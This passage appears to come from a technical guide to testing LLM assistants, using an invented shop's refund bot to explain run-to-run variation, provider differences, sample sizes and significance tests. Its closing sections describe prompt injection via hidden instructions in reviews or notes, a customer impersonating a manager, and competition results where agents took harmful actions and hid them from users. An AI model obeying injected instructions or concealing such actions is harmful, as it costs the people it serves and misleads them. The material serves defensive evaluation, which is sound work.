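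Another way is to calculate in FP32, which leaves rounding errors too small to matter in most cases. According to Yuan and colleagues, this doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. They also propose LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

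Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead of the software that runs it. They trained it to prefer its first choice more clearly, so that rounding would decide fewer steps. Compared with a model given ordinary training on the same mathematics problems, theirs had 35% fewer changed tokens, and the share of answers that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%, and weaker versions of the training lowered it by at least 1.3 points. Where tokens still changed, the gap between the first and second choices was just as large as before. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems, and the researchers trained only models with fewer than 500 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method is still an experiment, and testers cannot use it yet.

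The shop can't do any of this because it uses a model on its provider's servers. Unless the provider offers a deterministic mode, the shop has to accept that the text will vary.

### Computing resources in agent tests

An agent's score also depends on the machine it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of errors mostly unrelated to the model. Each task ran in a container, a closed-off environment with a set amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system shut down any container that went over the recommended amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system tolerated short overruns.

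Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same surrounding code and tasks, under six resource settings. These are three of them:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Extra resources, up to about three times the recommended amount, mostly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly changed because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed the task anyway. Beyond that amount, the extra resources let agents solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of software packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. A model that writes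 the mathematics from scratch can pass under the same limit, so the limit partly determines which approaches succeed.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends stating both the resources guaranteed to a task and the higher limit at which the system shuts it down. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard leads under 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match.

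The shop's assistant needs little memory, but it does have time limits. Anthropic noticed, but did not measure, that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when it is busy. The shop's team ran its baseline on a Monday morning. If it rechecks the fix on a Sunday night, fewer calls may reach the 120-second limit, and the pass rate could rise even if the fix does nothing. If the old version is still available, the team can avoid this by alternating between the old and new versions over the same few hours, so that a slow period affects both.

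### One model, several providers

Copies of the same open model do not all behave alike. One reason is the inference engine, the program that loads the model and generates text with it. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models in five engines and compared them with a sixth, a standard reference program. They used the same weights, prompts and GPU, set the temperature to 0 and sent one request at a time. The biggest difference was for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

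| Engine | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5% |
| vLLM | 78.3% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% |
| SGLang | 78.2% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% |

Most of the 16.6-point range comes from one engine, Ollama. Without it, the range is about 5 points. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to default settings, which a tester can correct, and partly to rounding in the methods engines use to run faster. The engine also affects safety tests, where the same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) varied by 8.9 points between engines.

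When the engine changed, the models kept their ranking from the reference program in 19 of 20 comparisons, and the exception involved two models with similar scores. This is only partly reassuring for the shop, because a recheck compares two versions of one assistant, and their scores may be just as close. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even within one engine, swapping only the component that computes attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) changed the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

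Results also differ between commercial providers of the same model. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for the open model gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and by up to 9.5 points on AIME 2025, which has just 30 questions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that providers can also offer different variants of a model. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some providers may use lower-precision versions without clearly saying so.

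However, a copy that differs from the original is not necessarily worse. *DiFR* (2025) compared several providers' copies of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy. Groq's was very close to it, while those from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. The larger differences could come from heavy compression of the weights or from something harmless, such as formatting the conversation differently before it reaches the model. The shop can keep its test results comparable by staying with one provider. If it uses a service that forwards requests to several providers, it can turn the forwarding off.

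### Noticing that an endpoint has changed

Even one provider's endpoint can change while its name stays the same. To detect a change, the tester has to compare two groups of replies and check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Comparing two single replies is not enough, because replies vary even when the endpoint has not changed.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to do this. Some providers return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, that is, the logarithms of the probabilities from which the decoder chooses. These carry much more information than the chosen token alone. The test has four steps:

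1. Send the single letter "x" ten times, ask for one token of output each time and save the log probabilities.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each token's log probability within each group, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

   S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i.
4. Pool the 20 results, split them at random into two groups of ten and recalculate S. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as in the original split.

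If nothing has changed, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so its S should be typical of random splits. A very small p-value means the endpoint has probably changed.

The researchers tried this on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. On average, an altered model produced a larger S than an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The equivalent figure was 88% for a test based on multiple-choice questions and 67% for one based on comparing longer texts. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the new method, $332 with the multiple-choice test and $146 with the text comparison.

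Chauvin and colleagues also checked 189 real endpoints every hour for over four months. They found nine likely changes at the provider Fireworks in a combined 4.1 years of monitoring, and 11 at Chutes in 13 years. Such an endpoint could easily change during a year of use. The method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of these changes may have made no practical difference.

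The main obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return log probabilities. For open models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers an alternative. The method takes one reply from the provider for each prompt and ranks it among many replies from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. Because the method can use ordinary prompts, a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognise the test requests and send them to the genuine model. For a closed model that returns no log probabilities, the shop needs a cruder check, such as rerunning a few dozen old scenarios and comparing pass rates and reply lengths.

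Any such test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to minimize the sum of these two error rates, which weights them equally. For constant monitoring, false alarms deserve more weight. An hourly check with a p-value threshold of 0.05 would produce about 438 false alarms a year. A daily check with a threshold of 0.001 would produce about one every three years.

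The team still has to decide how to respond to an alarm because, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out, text alone cannot prove which part of a service changed or whether the provider meant to change it, and a changed service is not necessarily worse. If the alarm comes between the baseline and the recheck, the shop needs a new baseline from the old assistant, just as it would if the provider had retired the snapshot.

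### Removing variation or measuring it

Faults are easier to find when a system always gives the same output for the same input, because a different output then means that something has changed. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for finding out, for example, whether a parser or a tool definition caused a change in behaviour. Thinking Machines Lab adds that people who get used to small unexplained differences may overlook real bugs among them.

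Exact repetition has limited use for rechecking a fix. The fix changes the system prompt or the code, so the model usually receives different text, and when two options are almost equally likely, it may switch between them for reasons unrelated to the fix. Exact repetition also hides how often a failure occurs. Suppose the old assistant breaks the refund limit in one out of ten ordinary runs. A deterministic test will break the limit every time or never, so the team can't use it to measure that rate. The shop needs to know the rate because its live assistant's behavior varies.

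Repeated runs measure that rate and work with any provider, but they cost more. The next section gives the number of runs a comparison needs. When there is enough computing power, Yuan and colleagues also recommend sampling several times at a temperature above 0 and reporting the average with error bars. They reserve FP32 for testers who can do only a single run at temperature 0.

The shop can fix the test database, the clock and the computing limits, or even replay recorded tool results, and then run each scenario several times to measure the variation that remains in the model. But fixing these conditions hides one kind of failure. A recorded order lookup never times out, so the team needs separate scenarios in which it deliberately makes the lookup fail.

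## How many runs a before-and-after comparison needs

Suppose the invented shop's team changes the assistant and reruns the scenario from the complaint 20 times, and the assistant keeps to the refund limit every time. How strongly this suggests that the change worked depends on how often the assistant exceeded the limit before the change.

If an assistant fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a team changes an assistant and then sees no failures in 20 runs. If the old assistant failed in 20% of runs, it would have produced that result only 0.8²⁰ = 1.2% of the time, so the change probably had an effect. If the old assistant failed in 2% of runs, it would have produced the same result 67% of the time, so the team would probably have seen it without the change.

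| Failure rate | Chance of 20 clean runs | Clean runs needed to bring this chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

### An upper bound after clean runs

The team doesn't know the failure rate of the new assistant, but it can work out which rates would make its result surprising. It looks for the rate at which n clean runs would happen just 5% of the time:

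(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When every run is clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14% for 20 runs, 3% for 100 and 1% for 299. For larger numbers of runs, n, the bound is approximately 3/n. The true rate may be zero, but if it were above 14%, fewer than one in 20 sets of 20 runs would be clean.

Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turns written requirements into formal engineering models. The system succeeded in all 604 test cases, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at about 0.5%, but only for the mixture of prompts and models in the test.

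Rules of thumb often involve far fewer runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 20 for checking safety constraints and 20 to 50 for detecting regressions. After 10 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and after 50 it could be as high as 6%, so these run counts suit frequent failures better than rare, serious ones.

The usual formula for error bars is unreliable for small samples and for runs that all pass. It estimates the standard error as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed pass rate and n is the number of runs. After 20 passes in 20 runs, p̂ is 1 and the error bar has zero width, as if the team knew that the assistant never failed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known pass rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only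 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller sets. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact method, the source of the bound above, a little too cautious. For 20 clean runs the choice makes little difference, since the exact two-sided interval allows a failure rate of up to 16.8% and the Wilson interval up to 16.1%.

### When the runs are not independent

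All these figures are valid only if every run has the same chance of failing and no run affects another. Testing software can easily break these conditions. If it stores replies and returns the stored one whenever a message is repeated, 20 runs give no more information than one. If it doesn't reset the database between runs, an assistant that wrongly refunds the $340 coat in the first run may find the order already refunded in the other 19, and the team counts one failure where there might have been four.

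The timing of the runs matters as well as their number. If the assistant breaks the limit only when the order lookup is slow, every run in a quiet half-hour will be clean, whether the team does 20 or 200. The team should switch off stored replies, reset the database before each run and spread the runs over different times of day.

### The baseline is an estimate too

The 1.2% figure assumes that the old assistant's failure rate is known to be 20%, but the team has to estimate that rate from the shop's baseline, which has five runs per scenario. If one of the five runs failed, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.5% to 72%.

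The old assistant therefore needs more runs of this scenario as well. Fisher's exact test can then compare the two versions. If the old assistant fails in 4 of 20 runs and the new one in none of 20, the test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven when four failures are distributed at random among the 40 runs. That probability is about 11%, which is much weaker evidence than 1.2%. With 40 runs of each version, and eight failures by the old assistant and none by the new one, it is about 0.5%.

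### Comparing the whole set

The fix may also have changed how the assistant handles other requests. To check, the team compares one run of each of its original 200 scenarios before and after the fix:

| | Passes after | Fails after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed before** | 171 | 5 | 176 |
| **Failed before** | 14 | 10 | 24 |
| **Total** | 185 | 15 | 200 |

The pass rate has risen from 88% to 92.5%. McNemar's exact test checks whether chance could explain this. It uses only the 19 scenarios whose result changed, since the other 181 do not favour either version. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls the two kinds of change "fixes" and "breaks". Here there were 14 fixes and 5 breaks. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and the chance of 14 or more fixes would be 3.2%. Doubling this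 to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction gives p = 0.064.

A gain of nine scenarios is therefore not clearly distinguishable from chance. With four breaks instead of five, p would have been 0.031. The same paper gives an example with 20 test cases, eight fixes and one break, for which p is 0.039. Only nine results changed in that example, but a larger share of the changes were fixes.

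Treating the two pass rates as coming from separate sets of scenarios would give a p-value of about 0.13. Pairing removes some noise because difficult scenarios tend to be difficult for both versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends pairing wherever two models have answered the same questions.

Miller's own method averages the differences in score on each scenario and calculates a standard error from their spread. For the shop, it gives a gain of 4.5 points with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 8.7. This interval excludes zero, so the result is significant by the usual convention, but it isn't under the exact test. Both calculations are correct, but the result is close to the threshold for significance, so a team that picks its test after seeing the data can report whichever answer it prefers.

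### The five new failures

The five breaks are a problem even if the overall result improves. One of them might be a $340 refund to the customer who pretends to be the store manager, which could matter more to the shop than all 14 fixes.

Fixes and breaks may also be noise. Suppose 50 of the scenarios each pass 90% of the time with either version. Running each once before and once after would produce, on average, 4.5 fixes and 4.5 breaks even though nothing had changed. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed items in one run and eight in a retest. The totals were close, but its verdict was the same in both runs on only 11 of the items.

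To find out, the team can run each of the five scenarios another 20 times on both the old and the new assistant. It should leave out the original runs, because it chose these scenarios for having failed in them. Someone should also read the transcripts, since five breaks with the same cause are one fault. The team should be equally suspicious of the 14 fixes, particularly if it wants to tell anyone that a specific problem has been fixed.

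Testing many scenarios separately can also produce false alarms, up to ten on average for 200 tests with a threshold of 0.05 each. The Holm adjustment addresses this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. With five scenarios, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one misses its limit.

### The scenarios tested and the wider class

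The team can mean two things by "the assistant has improved". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The fixed set is a sample of those questions.

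If the shop wants to know whether the new assistant does better on these 200 scenarios, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs, and enough runs will remove nearly all of it. If it wants to know whether the assistant does better on similar requests in general, it also has to allow for the chance that a different 200 scenarios would have given a different result. More runs of the same scenarios cannot reduce that second uncertainty.

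Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, the common method of dividing the standard deviation of all results by √n gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

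They also tried generalized linear mixed models, which other sciences have long used. A simple version estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and the difficulties are random draws from a common distribution. This model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires extra assumptions about the data, which an evaluator can partly check. The shop has only two versions of one assistant, so it has far less data to fit such a model.

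The difficulty estimates show that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The estimates can also help identify questions to check, since an unexpectedly difficult question may be faulty.

### More scenarios or more runs of each

A mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. A group of models averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about tables and one with logical arguments to judge. Results on the table questions varied less from run to run but more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic questions, and extra questions would help more with the tables.

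Miller gives a formula for planning this. With n scenarios and K runs of each on both versions, the smallest true difference that the test will detect 80% of the time, at a 5% significance level, is

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / n)

ω² measures how much the difference between the versions varies from scenario to scenario. σ²_A and σ²_B are the average variances between runs of the same scenario for the old and new versions. The 2.8 is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%. When only the scenarios in the set matter, ω² drops out.

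The table shows the effect of K, assuming that the scenarios are spread evenly from ones the assistant always fails to ones it always passes, and that their difficulty for the two versions has a correlation of 0.5. These assumptions make each σ² equal to 1/6 and ω² equal to 1/12. Miller's worked examples use 1/9 for ω² under the same assumptions, which appears to be a slip and makes the required numbers somewhat too large.

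| Scenarios and runs per version | Detectable difference on these scenarios | Detectable difference on similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 200 scenarios, 1 run each | 11.4 points | 12.8 points |
| 200 scenarios, 5 runs each | 5.1 points | 7.7 points |
| 200 scenarios, 10 runs each | 3.6 points | 6.8 points |
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 run each | 5.1 points | 5.7 points |

A team that wants to know about similar requests learns more from running 1,000 different scenarios once each than from running 200 scenarios five times each. The shop's figures would all be smaller because most of its scenarios nearly always pass. If 19 of 200 results change after the fix, running each scenario once could detect a difference of about 6 percentage points. If the fix raises the pass rate by 4.5 points, this test will miss the improvement about half the time.

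Other studies of fixed budgets also found that it is usually better to test new items before repeating runs. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), differences between items made up about 80% of the variance. Running every item three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spending the budget on new items first and then on reworded prompts. But once a team has used all its items, only repeats or rewordings can add information. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided a budget of 1,100 outputs between different programming tasks and repeated runs. Their method gave narrower intervals than random selection of runs in 15 of 16 cases, by a median of 30.6%.

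Writing a good scenario takes the shop much longer than running one, so it will usually run its whole set several times. If it runs 200 scenarios five times each, the 1,000 results are not independent, so Miller recommends averaging the runs of each scenario first and comparing the 200 averages.

### Related scenarios

Scenarios can be related to each other as well. If the team wrote five versions of each of 40 complaints, an assistant that mishandles one version will probably mishandle the other four, and 200 scenarios carry less information than they seem to. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

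design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

m is the number of scenarios in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5 the design effect is 3, so the shop's 200 scenarios are worth about 67 unrelated ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) compares predictions from this formula with real evaluation results and warns that a pilot study can mislead if versions of the same question appear in both the pilot and the held-out data.

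Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. Accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text. It almost doubled the standard error on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in many languages, and raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

Miller's correction needs a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that it still gave intervals that were too narrow for small data sets, and they prefer a Bayesian model that includes the grouping. More simply, the shop could give each complaint one score and compare the 40 scores. Similarly, it can count each matched pair as one result.

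### How consistent agents are

An assistant that always fails the same 40 of 200 scenarios has the same average pass rate, 80%, as one that fails every scenario a fifth of the time. An engineer can study the first assistant's 40 failures and fix them, whereas the second assistant might fail with any customer.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference. They run each task five times, calculate the share of successes p̂, give the task a consistency score of (2p̂ − 1)², and average the scores over the tasks.

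| Successes in five runs | Consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

In one of their examples, an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three of five attempts and scores 0.04. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the pass rate. Scores from different numbers of runs are also not comparable. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.20, because five results can never split evenly.

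The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which earlier work had found errors. They set the temperature to zero where they could.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives agents consistency scores of only 0.55 to 0.87. The agent with the lowest score succeeded in 50.3% of its runs. Another succeeded in just 16.7% but scored 0.80, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

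Rabanser and colleagues measured overall reliability by combining consistency, robustness and predictability, and found that it had improved only slightly in 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Their results cover two benchmarks with one agent program for each, so another program could give different results. The preprint's figures are also out of date, because an error in its formula gave a score of 0 to every task whose five results were not all the same.

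In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the Princeton researchers urged NIST to make several runs per task a basic requirement of evaluation rather than an option. The shop already has five runs of each scenario in its baseline, so it can calculate the same scores without more runs and see which scenarios vary most.

### Looking at the results early

Engineers like to check results as they come in and stop testing when the results look good. This makes false positives more common, because each check is another chance for a random result to cross the threshold. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated tests of a fair coin and checked the results after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. In 16.5% of the simulations, a test at the 5% significance level wrongly indicated at some point that the coin was unfair. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), ordinary methods wrongly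 ranked six equally good models in 30% to 51% of simulations when the results were checked 200 times, but in less than 4% when there was a single planned check.

The shop can make this mistake even if it runs no statistical tests. Suppose an engineer adjusts the system prompt, runs the complaint scenario 20 times, sees a failure and adjusts the prompt again, until one version gives 20 clean runs. If none of the adjustments has any effect and the assistant still fails in 10% of runs, each version has a 12% chance of passing all 20. The chance that at least one of five versions does so is 48%. The engineer therefore needs to test the final version again on a fresh set of runs.

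A team that wants to check results early can plan for it. The simplest way is to divide the 5% among the checks, for example by requiring p < 0.01 at each of five. Anytime-valid methods allow any number of checks but give somewhat wider intervals. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach and stops when an estimate is precise enough. For this to work, the items must be in random order and the model must stay the same throughout. Inspect, a popular testing program, does not shuffle items by default. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) points out that a test whose length depends on its results may stop at a different point next time, which makes it harder to repeat.

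*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to failures nobody has seen yet. It builds on a 1950s estimate of the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets belongs to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If the shop has read 1,000 conversations and found six kinds of failure that occurred once each, the chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 0.6%. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this chance that stays valid however often the team looks, so testing can stop when the bound falls below a limit chosen in advance. On real sessions with coding agents, their bound was tighter than the older method's, even when the older method allowed for only a single look. In its basic form, the method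 requires test conversations that resemble real use, and the answer depends on what the team counts as a new kind of failure.

### Setting the threshold beforehand

The rule for passing has to be set before the runs begin. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* specified its main comparisons in writing before running any model on the main set of items, and labelled the rest exploratory. The shop can do the same in the dated plan it already keeps.

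A rule for deciding when repeated runs have settled on a stable result must be worded exactly. The documentation for Sarkar's rule described a tolerance relative to the average, but the code used an absolute one, and the two versions classed 80 and 50 of 98 cases as stable. The rule also could not fail, because at the last step it compared the average of all the runs with itself.

A comparison needs more than pass and fail, because a p-value above 0.05 may mean either that nothing got worse or that the test had too few runs to detect a drop. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for regression-testing agents, therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". Before testing, the team chooses a significance level, the smallest drop that matters and the desired probability of detecting a drop of that size. The result is a fail if the drop is both significant and large enough to matter. If there is no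 significant drop, the result is a pass only if the test had enough runs to detect one that matters. Any other result is inconclusive, and the team has to do more runs or accept the uncertainty.

For the complaint scenario, the team might require no failures in 59 runs, which gives an upper bound of 5%. It could instead allow one failure in 93, which gives the same bound. The rules differ in how often they reject a good fix:

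| Rule | Chance of passing if the assistant still fails in 5% of runs | If it fails in 1% | If it fails in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 59 runs | 5% | 55% | 94% |
| At most one failure in 93 runs | 5% | 76% | 99.6% |

Allowing one failure is reasonable for a needless referral, which takes the shop's staff a few minutes. The team would want to investigate even one refund above the limit in 93 runs, so the stricter rule suits that failure better. If a failure rate of up to 5% is still too high for such refunds, the team needs either 299 clean runs, which lower the bound to 1%, or a check in the refund tool that blocks the payment whatever the model does.

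## Testing with adversarial inputs

The failure rates in the previous section apply to customers who ask for a refund in whatever words occur to them. Someone trying to cheat the invented shop can study the assistant's responses and try new wording after each refusal, and may need to succeed only once. Suppose that one of 1,000 ways to ask for a refund on the $340 coat reliably gets the money. Ordinary customers will seldom use it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others.

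The attacker may be the customer, like the one who pretends to be the store manager. The attacker may also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the assistant reads as it works, such as a product review or a courier's delivery note. The assistant can turn down a dishonest customer, but in a prompt injection the customer is usually innocent, so the assistant should ignore the hidden instructions and still deal with the request. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that a defence which stops attacks by abandoning the user's task has not solved the problem.

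### Describing the attacker

The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one of a stated number of attempts works. Both depend on who is attacking. If testers have ten minutes and know nothing about the assistant, they will get a low rate for almost any assistant. The shop's record of an attack test therefore needs some extra fields. These entries are invented:

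| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Access | One customer account; can send chat messages and write a note on the returns form, which the assistant reads |
| Knowledge | Knows the $200 limit and the approval rule; has not seen the system prompt or tool definitions |
| Feedback | Sees the replies and whether the money arrives, but not the tool calls or the model's reasoning |
| Attempts | 50 conversations per scenario, each with up to 10 messages |
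| Tools and budget | Two testers for two days; one attack-writing model, with its snapshot and prompt attached; $300 of usage |
| Version attacked | Application build 5.8.2 with system prompt 31 |
| Safeguards | Content filter on; refund tool's block on single payments above $200 on |
| Success | More than $200 paid in one conversation with no human approval on file; blocked attempts counted separately |

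He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. This assumption is reasonable because system prompts leak and an attacker can learn a lot by experiment. The shop could run one test with the limited knowledge listed in the table and another in which the testers have read the system prompt.

Filters can change which model answers a request, which complicates the record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a coding test in which 9.26% of attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1's filters pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid answers in this test. No attack worked on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the filters had already removed the requests they flagged, so this doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled those. The card also corrects a labelling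 error in earlier cards, where some runs marked "without thinking" had used reasoning because a default setting had changed.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models with prompt injections (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least once, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

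The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. The organisers asked providers to switch off their filters, and most of the models ran without reasoning.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, because real attackers would usually know less. The bound holds only for attackers of similar skill and persistence, since a better search could find more vulnerabilities.

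An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other conditions. The shop loses its money whether or not the assistant mentions the refund, so its definition would count the harmful action alone, and Gemini's rate would have been almost twice as high.

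The choice of denominator matters just as much. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and Dziemian and colleagues divide the successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%. Success can also be counted by scenario. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found a working attack in each of the 37.

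### Success over repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, as for a series of clean runs. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate of one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
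| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A model that passes many adversarial tests may still be vulnerable to an attacker who can keep trying. If 299 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 1%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound on that chance to 5%, the team would need about 5,840 attempts without a success.

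The formula gives too high a probability if the team uses an average success rate from scenarios with different rates. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in one scenario and never works in another. The average rate is 1%, so the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The actual chance is 87% in the first scenario and 0% in the second, which averages 43%.

Published results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from another Gray Swan test of that model:

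| Attempts | Measured | Formula, using 4.7% for each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

Attempts are also not independent if the attacker learns from each refusal. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed, so the formula gives too low a figure. If the shop suspends an account after three suspicious requests, an attacker with one account cannot make 100 attempts. It is safer to choose a realistic number of attempts, make that many in each scenario and count the scenarios in which at least one succeeds.

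### CAISI's hijacking study

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, measured the effects of new attacks and repeated attempts. The tested agents ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which is now several generations old.

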